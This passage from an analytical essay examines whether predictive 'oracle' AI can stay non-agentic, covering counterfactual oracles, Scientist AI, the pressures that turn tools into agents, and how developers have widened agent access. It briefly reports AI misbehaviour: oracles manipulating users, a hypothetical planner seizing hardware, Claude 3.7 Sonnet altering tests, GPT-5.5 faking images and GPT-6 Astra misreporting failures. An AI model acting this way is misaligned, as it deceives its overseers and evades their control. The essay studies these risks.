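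The experiment illustrates the arithmetic but hardly tests the safety of the design, because a network with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons couldn't have manipulated anyone in the first place. It does show that an oracle can have influence without any incentive to use it. The forecast of 6 raised profits by 1.8, and the network earned nothing for that. (The other design in the same paper, an oracle that picks from a short list of answers, always has readers, so it can still be rewarded for self-fulfilling ones.)

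### The wrong world

Heitzig objects that the counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but anyone who asks the question intends to read the answer. An investor who budgets for the forecast profit of 6 will be wrong, because the forecast has already changed the profit to 7.8.

That seems right for the investor but not for everyone. A doctor who asks about a patient's risk is usually deciding whether to intervene, and so needs the counterfactual answer, which predicts what will happen if nobody does.

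Boeken and colleagues suggest making the forecast conditional on the reader's response. In their epidemic example, the forecaster would predict many cases without distancing and few with it. If the forecast affects the epidemic only through the decision about distancing, both predictions stay true whatever the government does. Climate scientists already do something similar when they project temperatures under several pollution scenarios.

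Rewarding such forecasts is harder than making them. Boeken and colleagues prove that the classical scoring rules generally fail to reward correct answers even for these forecasts. One difficulty is that a forecast can be checked only for the response people actually choose, so a forecaster might gain by steering them towards the response that is easier to predict. They propose other scoring methods that work under certain conditions. There may also be too many possible responses to list in advance, as when a start-up's prospects depend on thousands of people reacting in different ways.

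### Reporting a range by a fixed rule

Heitzig aims to remove the oracle's choice among self-consistent answers. The proposal leaves the oracle's influence in place, since people consult oracles in order to be influenced by what they learn. The oracle reports a set of numbers instead of a single one, and a rule set in advance determines which numbers are in it.

The rule allows for readers who narrow the answer down. Someone who hears "between 10% and 40%" might settle on 20% and act on that. Heitzig therefore requires the set to contain exactly the values that could come true if readers adopted some part of it or none of it. Many sets may pass this test, and the oracle must report the smallest, called the least fixed point. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that it exists.

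One can find this set by starting with the case where the oracle refuses to answer. The company in the experiment then earns 6, so 6 goes into the set. Announcing 6 would produce 7.8, so 7.8 goes in too. Announcing 7.8 would produce 8.88, and repeating this step gives values that rise towards 10.5. If the oracle may report only unbroken ranges and investors respond to the middle of a range, the answer is "between 6 and 10.5". When the oracle announces this range, the company earns 9.15, which lies inside it.

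The range therefore runs from the no-information baseline to the equilibrium. For questions about probabilities, Heitzig proves that this happens under two main conditions. Announcing a higher probability must never make the event less likely, and announcing a range must never produce a result outside those that announcing its individual values would produce.

The baseline matters a good deal when there are several equilibria. In Heitzig's worked version of the start-up example, the chance of success is 0.4 if the oracle says nothing. Announcing 0.4 would lower it to 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lower it to 0.23, and so on down to 0.1. Under the two conditions, the oracle would report a range of 0.1 to 0.4. It would never mention 0.9, because the chain cannot rise past the precarious value at 0.8. Heitzig defends this by arguing that readers who start from the baseline wouldn't reach 0.9 either.

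In Heitzig's full example, a wide range unsettles people and breaks the second condition, so the smallest set is the interval from 0.10 to about 0.26 plus scattered separate values above it. Heitzig also offers a variant that must include every self-consistent value. For the start-up, it gives a range of 10% to 90%, which treats the equilibria evenly but gives the founder very little information.

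The rule leaves the oracle nothing to choose, but it relies on the oracle's estimates of what would happen after every possible announcement. We can check only the estimate for the announcement it actually makes. Heitzig lists this as an open problem, and I think it is the most serious one, because a bias in the unchecked estimates would change the answer just as a free choice would.

Refusing to choose may also be the wrong policy for an oracle. Suppose silence in the bank example would leave a 70% chance of a run. The rule would then give a range of 70% to 90%, and publishing it could well make things worse. A central banker would much rather publish 10%, which would be equally honest and probably save the bank. Oesterheld and colleagues say that ideally an oracle would not think about how to influence the world at all, but that otherwise it should choose good fixed points over bad ones.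 Somebody then has to decide which ones are good.

### Scientist AI

Scientist AI, a project led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is the most ambitious current attempt to build a powerful predictor without goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system with two parts. One generates theories that explain the data, and the other uses them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. Scientists could use the system for research, and developers could use it to check the actions of less trustworthy AI systems.

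The proposal concedes that even a pure question-answerer could be viewed as an agent that acts through its users. If such a system aimed at long-run accuracy, it might benefit from making the world more predictable. Where several predictions would each come true if announced, it could in effect choose among them.

Bengio and colleagues respond with several safeguards. They would train the system on a fixed body of data, so that the effects of its answers could not affect its training. Each question would have only one correct probability, leaving no room for a hidden goal to influence the answer. The system would keep no memory between questions, and users could ask it to assume that its answer has no effect. A second copy could estimate whether releasing an answer would do harm, for example by swaying an election.

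They also expect the preference for simple theories to make hidden goals less likely. Each extra bit in a theory's description halves its initial probability, so ten bits of secret instructions would make the theory 1,024 times less likely. Still, they say this threat needs more research.

Later work partly replaced the assumption that answers have no effect. In *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose asking the system during training how likely an event would be if the system gave the answer *q*, for many values of *q*. The system then describes the consequences of each answer without choosing one. Fornasiere and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to ensure accurate replies to such questions.

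*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest version. It separates a Predictor, which estimates probabilities, from a Scaffold, a program that selects what to release. Training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning that it may correct the Predictor for misjudging whether a bank will fail, for example, but never reward or penalise it for helping to cause the failure.

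The Scaffold looks for a self-consistent answer, using the same kind of equation as Heitzig. If there are several, it chooses by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted harm. Heitzig offers another criterion, the least fixed point, which would leave no discretion. If no answer is self-consistent, the Scaffold can take the value that comes closest. It withholds the answer if the Predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount.

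The central theorem in the 2026 paper puts an upper bound of C × R on the probability of training a dangerous Predictor. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors, before training, among those with similar training error, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply such a share. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes.

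Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a Predictor that screens the replies of a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 users, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 replies to each. If 1% of Predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, only one in 10^20,000 would make all 10,000. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and they present the figure only as an illustration. I put little weight on it, because a single misconception about depression could cause thousands of these mistakes.

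The theorem is simple algebra, so the argument depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues admit that neither can be computed directly in practice. They also leave out misuse, the safety of agents built around the Predictor, and honest mistakes caused by limited data or computing power. One essential step, separating facts about the world from records of what people have claimed, exists so far only as a list of requirements. LawZero, the organisation developing the system, describes it as a predictor with no incentive to influence what happens next, but this does not address the effects of its answers.

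### Who still chooses

These designs can remove an answer's influence only by withholding the answer. An erasure does this, as does the Scaffold when it blocks a release, but then nobody benefits from the answer either.

The designs can take away the system's own choice over that influence. The counterfactual oracle gets no reward for the effects of its published answers. Heitzig's rule fixes the answer once the estimates are in, and Scientist AI leaves the choice to criteria that people have written down. This answers part of premise 3, that somebody or something can select an output for its effects. If these designs work as intended, the predictor no longer makes that selection, so it would not predict a bank's failure in order to cause it and get a better score.

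People can still use an honest oracle to influence events. A fund manager could ask it about all 26 companies and publish only the forecasts for those whose shares the fund already owns. Each of those companies would earn 30% more than its forecast, even though the oracle played no part in selecting which forecasts to publish. People can also build the predictor into an agent. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees do not rule this out, and developers have strong commercial reasons to do it.

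## Why tools get turned into agents

Anyone who owns an honest predictor can sell its answers or connect it to something that acts on them. The argument from usefulness to danger works only if many developers connect it. In 2011 and 2012, people were already giving reasons to expect this, some about planning and others about money or the way machines learn.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

In 2012, Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He complained that the institute simply assumed such an AI would be an agent. He described both tools and agents as first calculating, from a fixed set of data, which action would maximise some quantity. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action, its probable results and the alternatives that scored well. He believed that in nearly all modern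 software, programmers could write the first step separately and so choose whether to build a tool or an agent.

A medical tool of this kind would rank treatments, and doctors could question the ranking, change the criteria and run the tool again. Karnofsky thought describing such a program as "wanting" something was a category error, so he saw no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

Karnofsky also answered two objections. The first was that a tool would have to gather data. He replied that it could recommend what to collect, and that people could drop steps of human review once experience had shown they weren't needed. The second was that people racing for power would build agents anyway. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore research on making agents friendly, so the world would need security measures to stop them. These may be good replies to the Singularity Institute,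 but they don't save the case for confinement. A tool becomes an agent as people drop one review step after another, and in his second reply Karnofsky concedes that some developers may want to build an agent.

Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*. He thought that showing the user a plan is much harder to program than it sounds. The chess computer Deep Blue could tell you to move a pawn, but its full reason would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. Somebody has to write code that selects an explanation, and if it selects by the effect on the user's beliefs, the tool is already steering the user.

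In an example he took from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and dies by suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. This could happen only if the system scores its reports by their consequences. Karnofsky's tool scores treatments and then reports the best one, so the example shows the danger of a careless design but doesn't prove that every tool would behave this way.

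### A plan that uses the planner

Suppose a hospital asks its AI system for the best plan to shorten surgical waiting lists with the staff, money and equipment it already has. That equipment includes the AI system, which sits idle between questions and may be the most intelligent resource the hospital has. A good plan might well put the system in charge of rescheduling operations every hour.

In *Tools want to become agents*, Armstrong argues that for almost any goal, the best plan a tool could offer is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and that this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter. A plan could have much the same effect without saying so openly, for example by advising the staff to consult the system constantly and follow its recommendations.

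One commenter objected that people can ask for something finite, such as a million paperclips, and tell the system to stop there. The reply was that a tool can stop as instructed and still have suggested a plan that makes it an agent. That seems right, but nobody in the discussion showed that the argument holds outside a toy example.

Armstrong's argument requires a planner that considers plans in which it plays a part, and a scoring method that leaves out the risk of using it. Google Maps never recommends giving itself more control, because it only compares routes. A hospital could exclude every plan that gives its system more control, but it might then reject the plan that would shorten the waiting lists most. The hospital's managers could also notice on their own that the system is sitting idle. The argument is therefore more convincing as a claim about what owners will want than about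 the tools' own goals.

Bostrom described another route in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that the essayist Gwern quotes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Software that searches for a solution to a hard problem may first plan the search, including what data to gather and how to use its computing power. A sufficiently powerful search might produce a plan that begins by acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. The software would then act before giving anyone an answer. Ordinary confinement helps somewhat, because a program with fixed hardware and no network connection has few ways to carry out such a plan.

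### A loop around an oracle

A tool doesn't have to recommend its own conversion, because a very simple program can do the job. Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped build Skype, pointed this out in an exchange published as Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011). In the hospital, the program could work like this:

1. It asks the oracle which available action would shorten the waiting list most.
2. It carries out the answer through the hospital's booking system.
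3. It measures the result, adds it to the next question and returns to step 1.

The oracle may have no memory and no goal beyond the current question, but together with the program it makes an agent. The program supplies the goal and the persistence and relies on the oracle for all the skill. Tallinn's example was a program that repeatedly queries the oracle about which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

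Karnofsky agreed that such a loop would probably turn an oracle into a powerful agent. He doubted that sending data would accomplish as much as a well-funded, able-bodied person could. He also said that connecting Google Maps to a car was "neither easy nor tempting to any reasonable person". Companies now carry paying passengers in cars that choose a route and drive it. The separation between calculating and acting, which was meant to keep tools safe, also makes them easy to convert, because if one programmer can replace "execute" with "report", another can change it back.

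The loop can also run inside the oracle. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) counts an oracle as agentic if it breaks a goal into parts, writes its own intermediate questions, checks partial results and decides when to stop, even if it has no outside access. Such an oracle takes many steps without anyone approving each one, but its work has little effect on the outside world until somebody receives the answer.

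*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report, goes further and argues that an oracle in a persistent world is simply an agent whose actions are text, with less control and lower bandwidth than other agents. In a persistent world, today's answer affects tomorrow's questions, so an oracle that aims only to minimise its future errors has an incentive to manipulate users into asking easier questions and to make the world more predictable. For example, a medical oracle might make fewer errors by getting doctors to ask mostly about colds.

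The oracle has that incentive only if its objective covers later answers as well as the current one, and designs such as the counterfactual oracle and Scientist AI are meant to remove it. But the classification is useful even for an oracle with no such incentive, because it makes agency a matter of degree. One hospital might consult its oracle once a year, another might consult it hourly and nearly always follow its advice, and a third might connect it to the booking system. These hospitals differ in how much the oracle controls and how often anyone checks it, and there is no sharp boundary where the oracle becomes an agent.

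### The cost of waiting for people

Gwern argues that agents are worth more than tools because people are slow and expensive. The reasoning rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up one part of a process. If that part takes a share *p* of the total time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole process speeds up by

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

However large *s* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). In Gwern's example, a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, so improving the algorithm can never make the system more than twice as fast.

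Suppose a medical system needs 60 minutes to analyse a case and a doctor needs 10 minutes to approve the result. Removing the doctor would cut the total from 70 minutes to 60, and few hospitals would take the risk for that. If the system becomes 100 times faster, the total falls to 10.6 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the doctor. Removing the doctor would now make the process almost 18 times faster. Each time the system gets faster, the doctor's 10 minutes become a larger share of the total.

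People can also become the main source of errors. In "advanced chess", a person plays with the help of a computer. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. By around 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponent had made a mistake, sometimes just by clicking on the wrong square. Such a change is easy to notice in chess because each game has a clear result within hours. A hospital might need years of patient outcomes to find out whether its doctors were still catching more errors than they caused.

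Gwern's most revealing commercial example is YouTube, which replaced a system that predicted the next video with one trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. The lead researcher called this the site's biggest single launch improvement in two years and explained that YouTube could now "lead the users toward a different state". Premise 3 says somebody could start selecting outputs for their later effects, and YouTube did so because it worked better. The change didn't remove any human review, since nobody had been approving recommendations individually.

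Genewein and colleagues also expect pressure to make AI systems autonomous, because human feedback for training and oversight is slow and costly to collect. They acknowledge that superhuman performance may not require an agent, but think the most influential systems will probably be fully autonomous.

Amdahl's law can also be a reason to keep people involved. If a drug trial lasts two years, skipping a day of human review saves about 0.1% of the time. Genewein and colleagues note that chemical reactions and living organisms limit how fast AI can do research, and where these limits apply, careful review adds relatively little delay. The pressure to remove people should therefore be strongest where actions are fast and frequent, as in trading or programming, and weakest where each action takes months.

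Critics of Gwern's essay also point out that much software has stayed passive. A spreadsheet does nothing until somebody opens it, and for decades no rival displaced it by acting unprompted. Yudkowsky counted lines of code and reached the opposite conclusion. Computers reallocate memory and cars adjust their fuel mix without user approval. Both observations are correct. Spreadsheet users have information about their problem that the software lacks, while hardly anyone has a useful opinion about memory allocation. Software tends to wait for a person's input when that input is worth more than the delay, so better AI should produce more agents only as it makes people's input less valuable.

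Even where speed matters most, owners limit what they let programs do. A high-frequency trading firm cannot have a person approve each order, and in 2012 a faulty program cost the American firm Knight Capital more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Yet trading firms want fast programs that stay within preset limits, not programs with goals of their own that might lose money or break the law. American rules also require brokers to check orders automatically against preset limits. Trading therefore supports only part of premise 4. It shows the value of faster and less supervised outputs but not of a wider range of outputs, since these programs place orders constantly and can do almost nothing else.

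### Learning by acting

Gwern also claims that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a drug works only above some dose between 0 and 1,000 milligrams, and each test gives a clear yes or no. Finding the threshold to within a milligram takes about a thousand tests if the doses are random. A system that chooses each dose can start at 500 and halve the remaining range every time, so it needs ten tests, because 2^10 is 1,024. If ε is the acceptable error as a share of the range, the number of tests grows roughly with 1/ε for random doses but only with log(1/ε) for chosen ones.

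The same principle applies to computation, since a program can work longer on hard cases and stop early on easy ones. It also applies to experience. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to predict moves in human games of Go, but it became superhuman by playing against itself and reaching positions that no human game had contained. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent is never worse than a tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, because it can always choose to only answer.

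These examples show that choosing helps, but most of the choices affect nothing outside the computer. AlphaGo's games against itself changed nothing beyond the machines it ran on, so a fully confined system could have played them. The ten drug tests affect patients, but a doctor could approve all ten, much as Karnofsky proposed. Approval becomes impractical only when a system has to run very many experiments on the real world, as YouTube's recommender does with its viewers. In those cases, the argument about intelligence reduces to the earlier argument that people are slow and expensive.

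The proof also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, so it is weak evidence of what a developer can build on a given budget. Gwern acknowledges that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train.

### Where the capability comes from

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, built his reply around that difficulty. In *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023), he compared a language model to a forklift, which adds strength to whoever drives it but has no aims. Developers had built models such as GPT-4 almost entirely by training them to predict the next piece of text. Training by prediction is efficient because every word in an existing document provides a correction, whereas an agent has to act and wait for a reward. Barak estimated that prediction accounted for 99.9% of the computing power behind a chatbot or a trading agent built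 on such a model. On this view, tools and agents have different roles instead of competing. A large passive model supplies most of the capability, and a small adapter turns it into whatever people need.

Barak didn't deny that developers would build agents or that agents would be useful. His claim was about where their intelligence comes from, and it may even support the argument that tools will be turned into agents. If 99.9% of the cost goes into the model, which he compared to a forklift, someone who already owns one can turn it into an agent for about a thousandth of what it cost. A commenter similarly argued that developers could very easily turn such models into agents and that competition pushed them to do so.

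Barak also forecast that long-running AI systems would consist of parts whose short-term progress people can understand. For example, a self-driving car would cross America by solving many small driving problems. Nobody would train it by repeatedly starting it in New York and rewarding it only when it reached Los Angeles.

Since 2024, developers have put far more effort into reinforcement learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes 2018 to 2023 as the era of prediction training, which OpenAI scaled up a millionfold between GPT-1 and GPT-4. Developers then turned to training the resulting models further with reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same underlying model, GPT-4o, so all its gains over 18 months came from this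 later training. Scale AI, which supplies several leading developers, says in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) that most of its work is now on reinforcement learning, though it has an interest in promoting the trend.

Barak's 99.9% is therefore out of date. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a marketing firm's article, reports that the software company Cursor used more computing power on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than went into the prediction training of the underlying model. The broader claim has held up better, because reinforcement learning still starts from a model that prediction training has already made capable. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes a researcher who thinks prediction training is on hold until the easy gains from reasoning run out. Epoch AI's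 *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and says its efficiency has probably improved a good deal.

The evidence on Barak's forecast about short steps is mixed. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) trained a fairly small model (14 billion parameters) on tasks of up to 50 turns across a set of simulated apps. It rewarded the model only for the final outcome, which is the New York to Los Angeles method applied to much shorter tasks. This worked, and it helped most on the hardest tasks and on apps the model had never seen in training. But longer attempts take more time and can fail in more ways before they can be scored, so training used at most 50 turns, and the model got 100 only afterwards. Fifty turns in a simulation is also far from months of work in a company.

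For Gwern, the shift is good evidence that systems learn a great deal by trial and error, but weaker evidence that they need freedom to act in the world, because much of the training uses mathematics problems or simulated environments.

Karnofsky's argument has weakened more. He pictured a program that first calculates what to do and then either reports the answer or carries it out. A model trained on long tasks learns to act, look at the result and act again, and it has no separate final step that a programmer can change from acting to reporting. Its operators can still require their approval for every action, but they then lose the speed they probably bought it for.

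Such training can also teach a model to succeed in ways nobody wanted. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet occasionally passed programming tests by returning the expected values or altering the tests. This shows that the model pursued the reward instead of the task, but not that it wanted wider powers. Still, a system that takes shortcuts is less suited to having those powers.

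### Two developers

Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to keep their system's outputs narrow or widen them. In this made-up example, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B stays narrow | B widens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays narrow** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A widens** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B stays narrow, A gets 4 by widening and 3 by staying narrow. If B widens, A gets 2 by widening and 1 by staying narrow. A does better by widening whatever B does, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both widen and get 2, although each would get 3 if both stayed narrow.

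Suppose there is a penalty *f* for widening. If B stays narrow, A gets 4 − *f* by widening and 3 by staying narrow. If B widens, A gets 2 − *f* by widening and 1 by staying narrow. Any penalty above 1 therefore makes staying narrow better in both cases, so the developers get 3 each and neither is penalized. If a regulator catches only one offender in four, the penalty has to be above 4 to have the same effect.

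The penalty also has to apply to both A and B. If only A faces a penalty of 2, A stays narrow and gets 1, while B widens and gets 4. Genewein and colleagues make the same point about countries, arguing that competition discourages any one of them from slowing down alone and that development may move to wherever the rules are weakest.

The result depends heavily on the payoffs. Suppose customers distrust wide systems, so that a developer who widens alone gets 2 instead of 4. Widening is then a mistake as long as the rival stays narrow, and two developers who trust each other to stay narrow can both do so. If most of the harm instead falls on outsiders, both developers might get 5 when both widen. They would then face no dilemma and would presumably lobby against any penalty.

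The game also assumes that the developers choose only once. If they expect to keep meeting and can see what the other has done, each can threaten to widen forever once the other does. Let *d* be the chance of another round. Staying narrow is worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total, while widening now is worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*), so staying narrow is at least as good if *d* is at least one half. The threat works only if rivals can inspect each other's outputs, but a developer can easily hide how much autonomy it gives a system it uses only internally.

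Repetition does not help if the first winner can take control of the world, and an owner who expects to gain that much has little reason to fear a fine. Tallinn asked Karnofsky whether rival owners of powerful tools would face enormous pressure to minimise the time their systems spent waiting for people. Karnofsky agreed but thought it hardly mattered, because the first reckless owner could probably take control of the world even with a tool.

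In less extreme races, the penalty can rise after something goes wrong. Genewein and colleagues suggest that a large, visible accident or a credible near miss could change public opinion, liability and regulation enough to make further steps commercially unworkable, even if still technically possible.

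## How far developers have widened access

In the made-up game above, both developers end up widening their systems' outputs. Real developers have done the same. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the chatbot could affect the world only through the people who read its answers. Four years later, companies sell systems that run software, direct other agents and control robots.

### From chat to unattended work

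| Date | Release | What the system could newly reach | What the developer offered it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Its readers | Answering questions, drafting text, explaining code |
| March 2023 | Web browsing in ChatGPT | Web pages, which it could read but not fill in | Answers about recent events |
| March 2023 | Code interpreter in ChatGPT | A sealed-off computer without internet access | Analysing data, doing mathematics, converting files |
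| October 2024 | Computer use (Anthropic) | Any program that a person can work with a screen, mouse and keyboard | Repetitive office work, testing software, research |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Projects lasting a day or more, large teams of other agents, robots | The hardest technical work, such as moving a company's software to a new system |

When OpenAI announced browsing and the code interpreter, it said that a model would be more useful if it could take limited actions for its users. But it restricted the browser to fetching pages, because transactions such as submitting a form carried more safety risks. Less than two years later, in January 2025, it released Operator, an agent that could fill in forms and order groceries, though users still had to enter their own payment details.

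Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a similar change among its staff in *When AI builds itself*. They used to copy short pieces of code from a chatbot into a text editor. Later, agents edited whole files, and now agents run the code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. Copying and pasting was tedious, but it let someone read each line before it ran.

Nobody could have followed the largest of these projects step by step as it ran. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the model formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, rewriting it in a language that a computer can check. Hinchcliffe (2026) says in *The Labor Cliff* that roughly 1,000 agents took part. If each agent took one action a minute, they took 1.8 million actions in total, and a person spending ten seconds to approve each one would have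 needed 5,000 hours. A computer could check the finished proof, but most customers cannot count on an automatic check of their results.

Most recently, developers have extended AI's access to the physical world. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that many of AI's potential benefits, such as faster laboratory research, depend on AI being able to act there. Anthropic is making the same claim as premise 4, but as marketing.

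### What the access buys

Customers pay well for agents. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its coding agent, Claude Code, had reached $1 billion in annualized revenue six months after its general release.

The best public measure of what agents can do for that money is the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). It contains 240 freelance projects that professionals had already completed, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent receives the client's brief and files and produces its own version. Human judges compare this with the professional's work, and the agent succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its version as at least equally good.

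In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 reached 16.1% in July 2026, compared with 8.3% for the company's Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Hinchcliffe cites Anthropic's November figures, in which Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and both Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%. Hinchcliffe warns that 41.3% is not the share of jobs AI could take over, because the index covers only certain kinds of project and leaves out most of what employment involves.

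Some of the rise came from giving the agents more to work with. According to The Decoder, each agent in the July set-up had up to 24 hours per project and a virtual computer with more than 30 professional programs, which it could operate through their graphical controls. A second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for revision. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 adds in *AI打工大排行* (2026) that Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project, compared with $50 for the other models. Better models clearly mattered too, because GPT-5.5 had much the same tools as Fable 5 and did less than half as well. But nobody can tell from these scores how much of the improvement came from the tools.

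The index also measures a rather safe kind of access. Mazeika and colleagues left out any project that required dealing with other people, so an agent can do all the work on an isolated machine and hand over files for the client to check before using them. The scores therefore show that agents do valuable work when they have tools and are left alone for hours, but not that anyone gains by letting them send emails or spend money. A shopping agent or an automated dispensary would test that better.

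Looking at the files isn't always enough. In one 3D modelling project, according to 新智元, GPT-5.5 submitted fake images of its 3D model, and a judge could discover this only by opening the model. When the researchers used AI judges to save money, the AI judges overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate nearly threefold.

Other tests suggest that employers still have good reasons to keep people involved. For *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave AI models tasks from their own jobs at the research group Epoch AI and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best models met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. In *How good are Fable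 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that those newer models also fell short of the standard for employees.

One exception was a simple chart-making task, which Hong and colleagues dropped from the test because Fable 5.1 usually got it right at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Karnofsky expected people to drop review in this way, which is sensible for an office even without pressure from competitors.

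### Code written inside the labs

AI developers also use their own agents. Anthropic says its engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. More code doesn't mean proportionally more progress, however. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that AI has sped up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3 (cited in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

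Amdahl's law shows how both numbers could be right. If writing code used to take 54% of the time and became eight times faster, the whole process would become only 1.9 times faster, because the other 46% would still go on things like choosing experiments and waiting for them to finish. This is only an illustration, since nobody has published the real shares, but it suggests that a lab that wants to go much faster will next have to let agents make some of the decisions as well as write the code.

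Google DeepMind reported a smaller effect. In October 2026, according to Decrypt, it said that AI wrote most of its production code without significantly speeding up its progress, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Claims that AI "writes most of the code" can therefore suggest less human control than there is, because a programmer who tells an agent what to build and rejects its first two attempts is still in charge despite writing no code.

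A month later the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because a lab can release models more often without improving faster overall if each release is a smaller step. Kavukcuoglu was also talking to the press about a product. But if agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models, as Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* (2026) reports, Google has given them a more valuable resource than a text editor.

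### Microsoft AI

Microsoft AI is a good test of whether competition weakens a developer's promises, because its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, made some unusually explicit ones. Before he joined Microsoft, Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, was calling for powerful AI to be licensed and contained (Axios, *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman*, 2023). According to Fortune (2025), a deal with OpenAI barred Microsoft from pursuing human-level AI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train. The two companies then renegotiated the deal, and in November 2025 Suleyman announced a new team to build what he called humanist superintelligence.

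Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, said that humanist superintelligence systems would mostly keep to particular domains, such as medicine, "with real restrictions on autonomy". He expected this to make them easier to contain, but admitted that nobody he had met could explain how to guarantee the safety of a system designed to keep getting smarter. Suleyman, who runs one of the competitors, also described a collective action problem close to premise 5, in which less safe systems might develop faster and operate more freely. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) described the new team as Microsoft's attempt to catch up in a race, although Suleyman rejects the idea of a race in his essay.

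MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief* reports another pledge, in which Suleyman promised to stop developing any system that might "run away from us". In January 2026 he criticised the industry for confusing containment, which limits what an AI can do, with alignment, which makes it care enough not to harm people. "You can't steer something you can't control," he wrote on X, in a post quoted in the news article *Microsoft AI CEO*. He argued that containment had to come first because alignment without it only amounts to asking an AI to behave well.

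In June 2026, Suleyman's *Building a hill-climbing machine* (2026) announced seven models, including one for coding agents that works inside Microsoft's programming tools. It also announced a service that trains models by reinforcement learning on a customer's own workflows, using records of the steps and decisions agents take as they work. Suleyman writes that Microsoft's systems "must remain tools", under human control, but doesn't mention containment or restrictions on autonomy. In July, Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* (2026) presented further models specialised for agents.

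This can be read as Microsoft retreating from its doctrine of restricted autonomy. Seven months after promising to restrict autonomy, the company was selling agents and training them to perform better. It had commercial reasons to do so. In June, Semafor judged that the best AI products had come from other companies and that more agentic AI would give Microsoft an opening. Suleyman's ambitions had also grown. eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO* quotes him saying that Microsoft had to be able to train models "at the absolute frontier". In the November essay, Microsoft had promised AI that would support human roles and not take them away. But in a February interview described by UTS (2026), an Australian university, Suleyman predicted that AI would absorb white-collar workers' jobs within 12 to 18 months.

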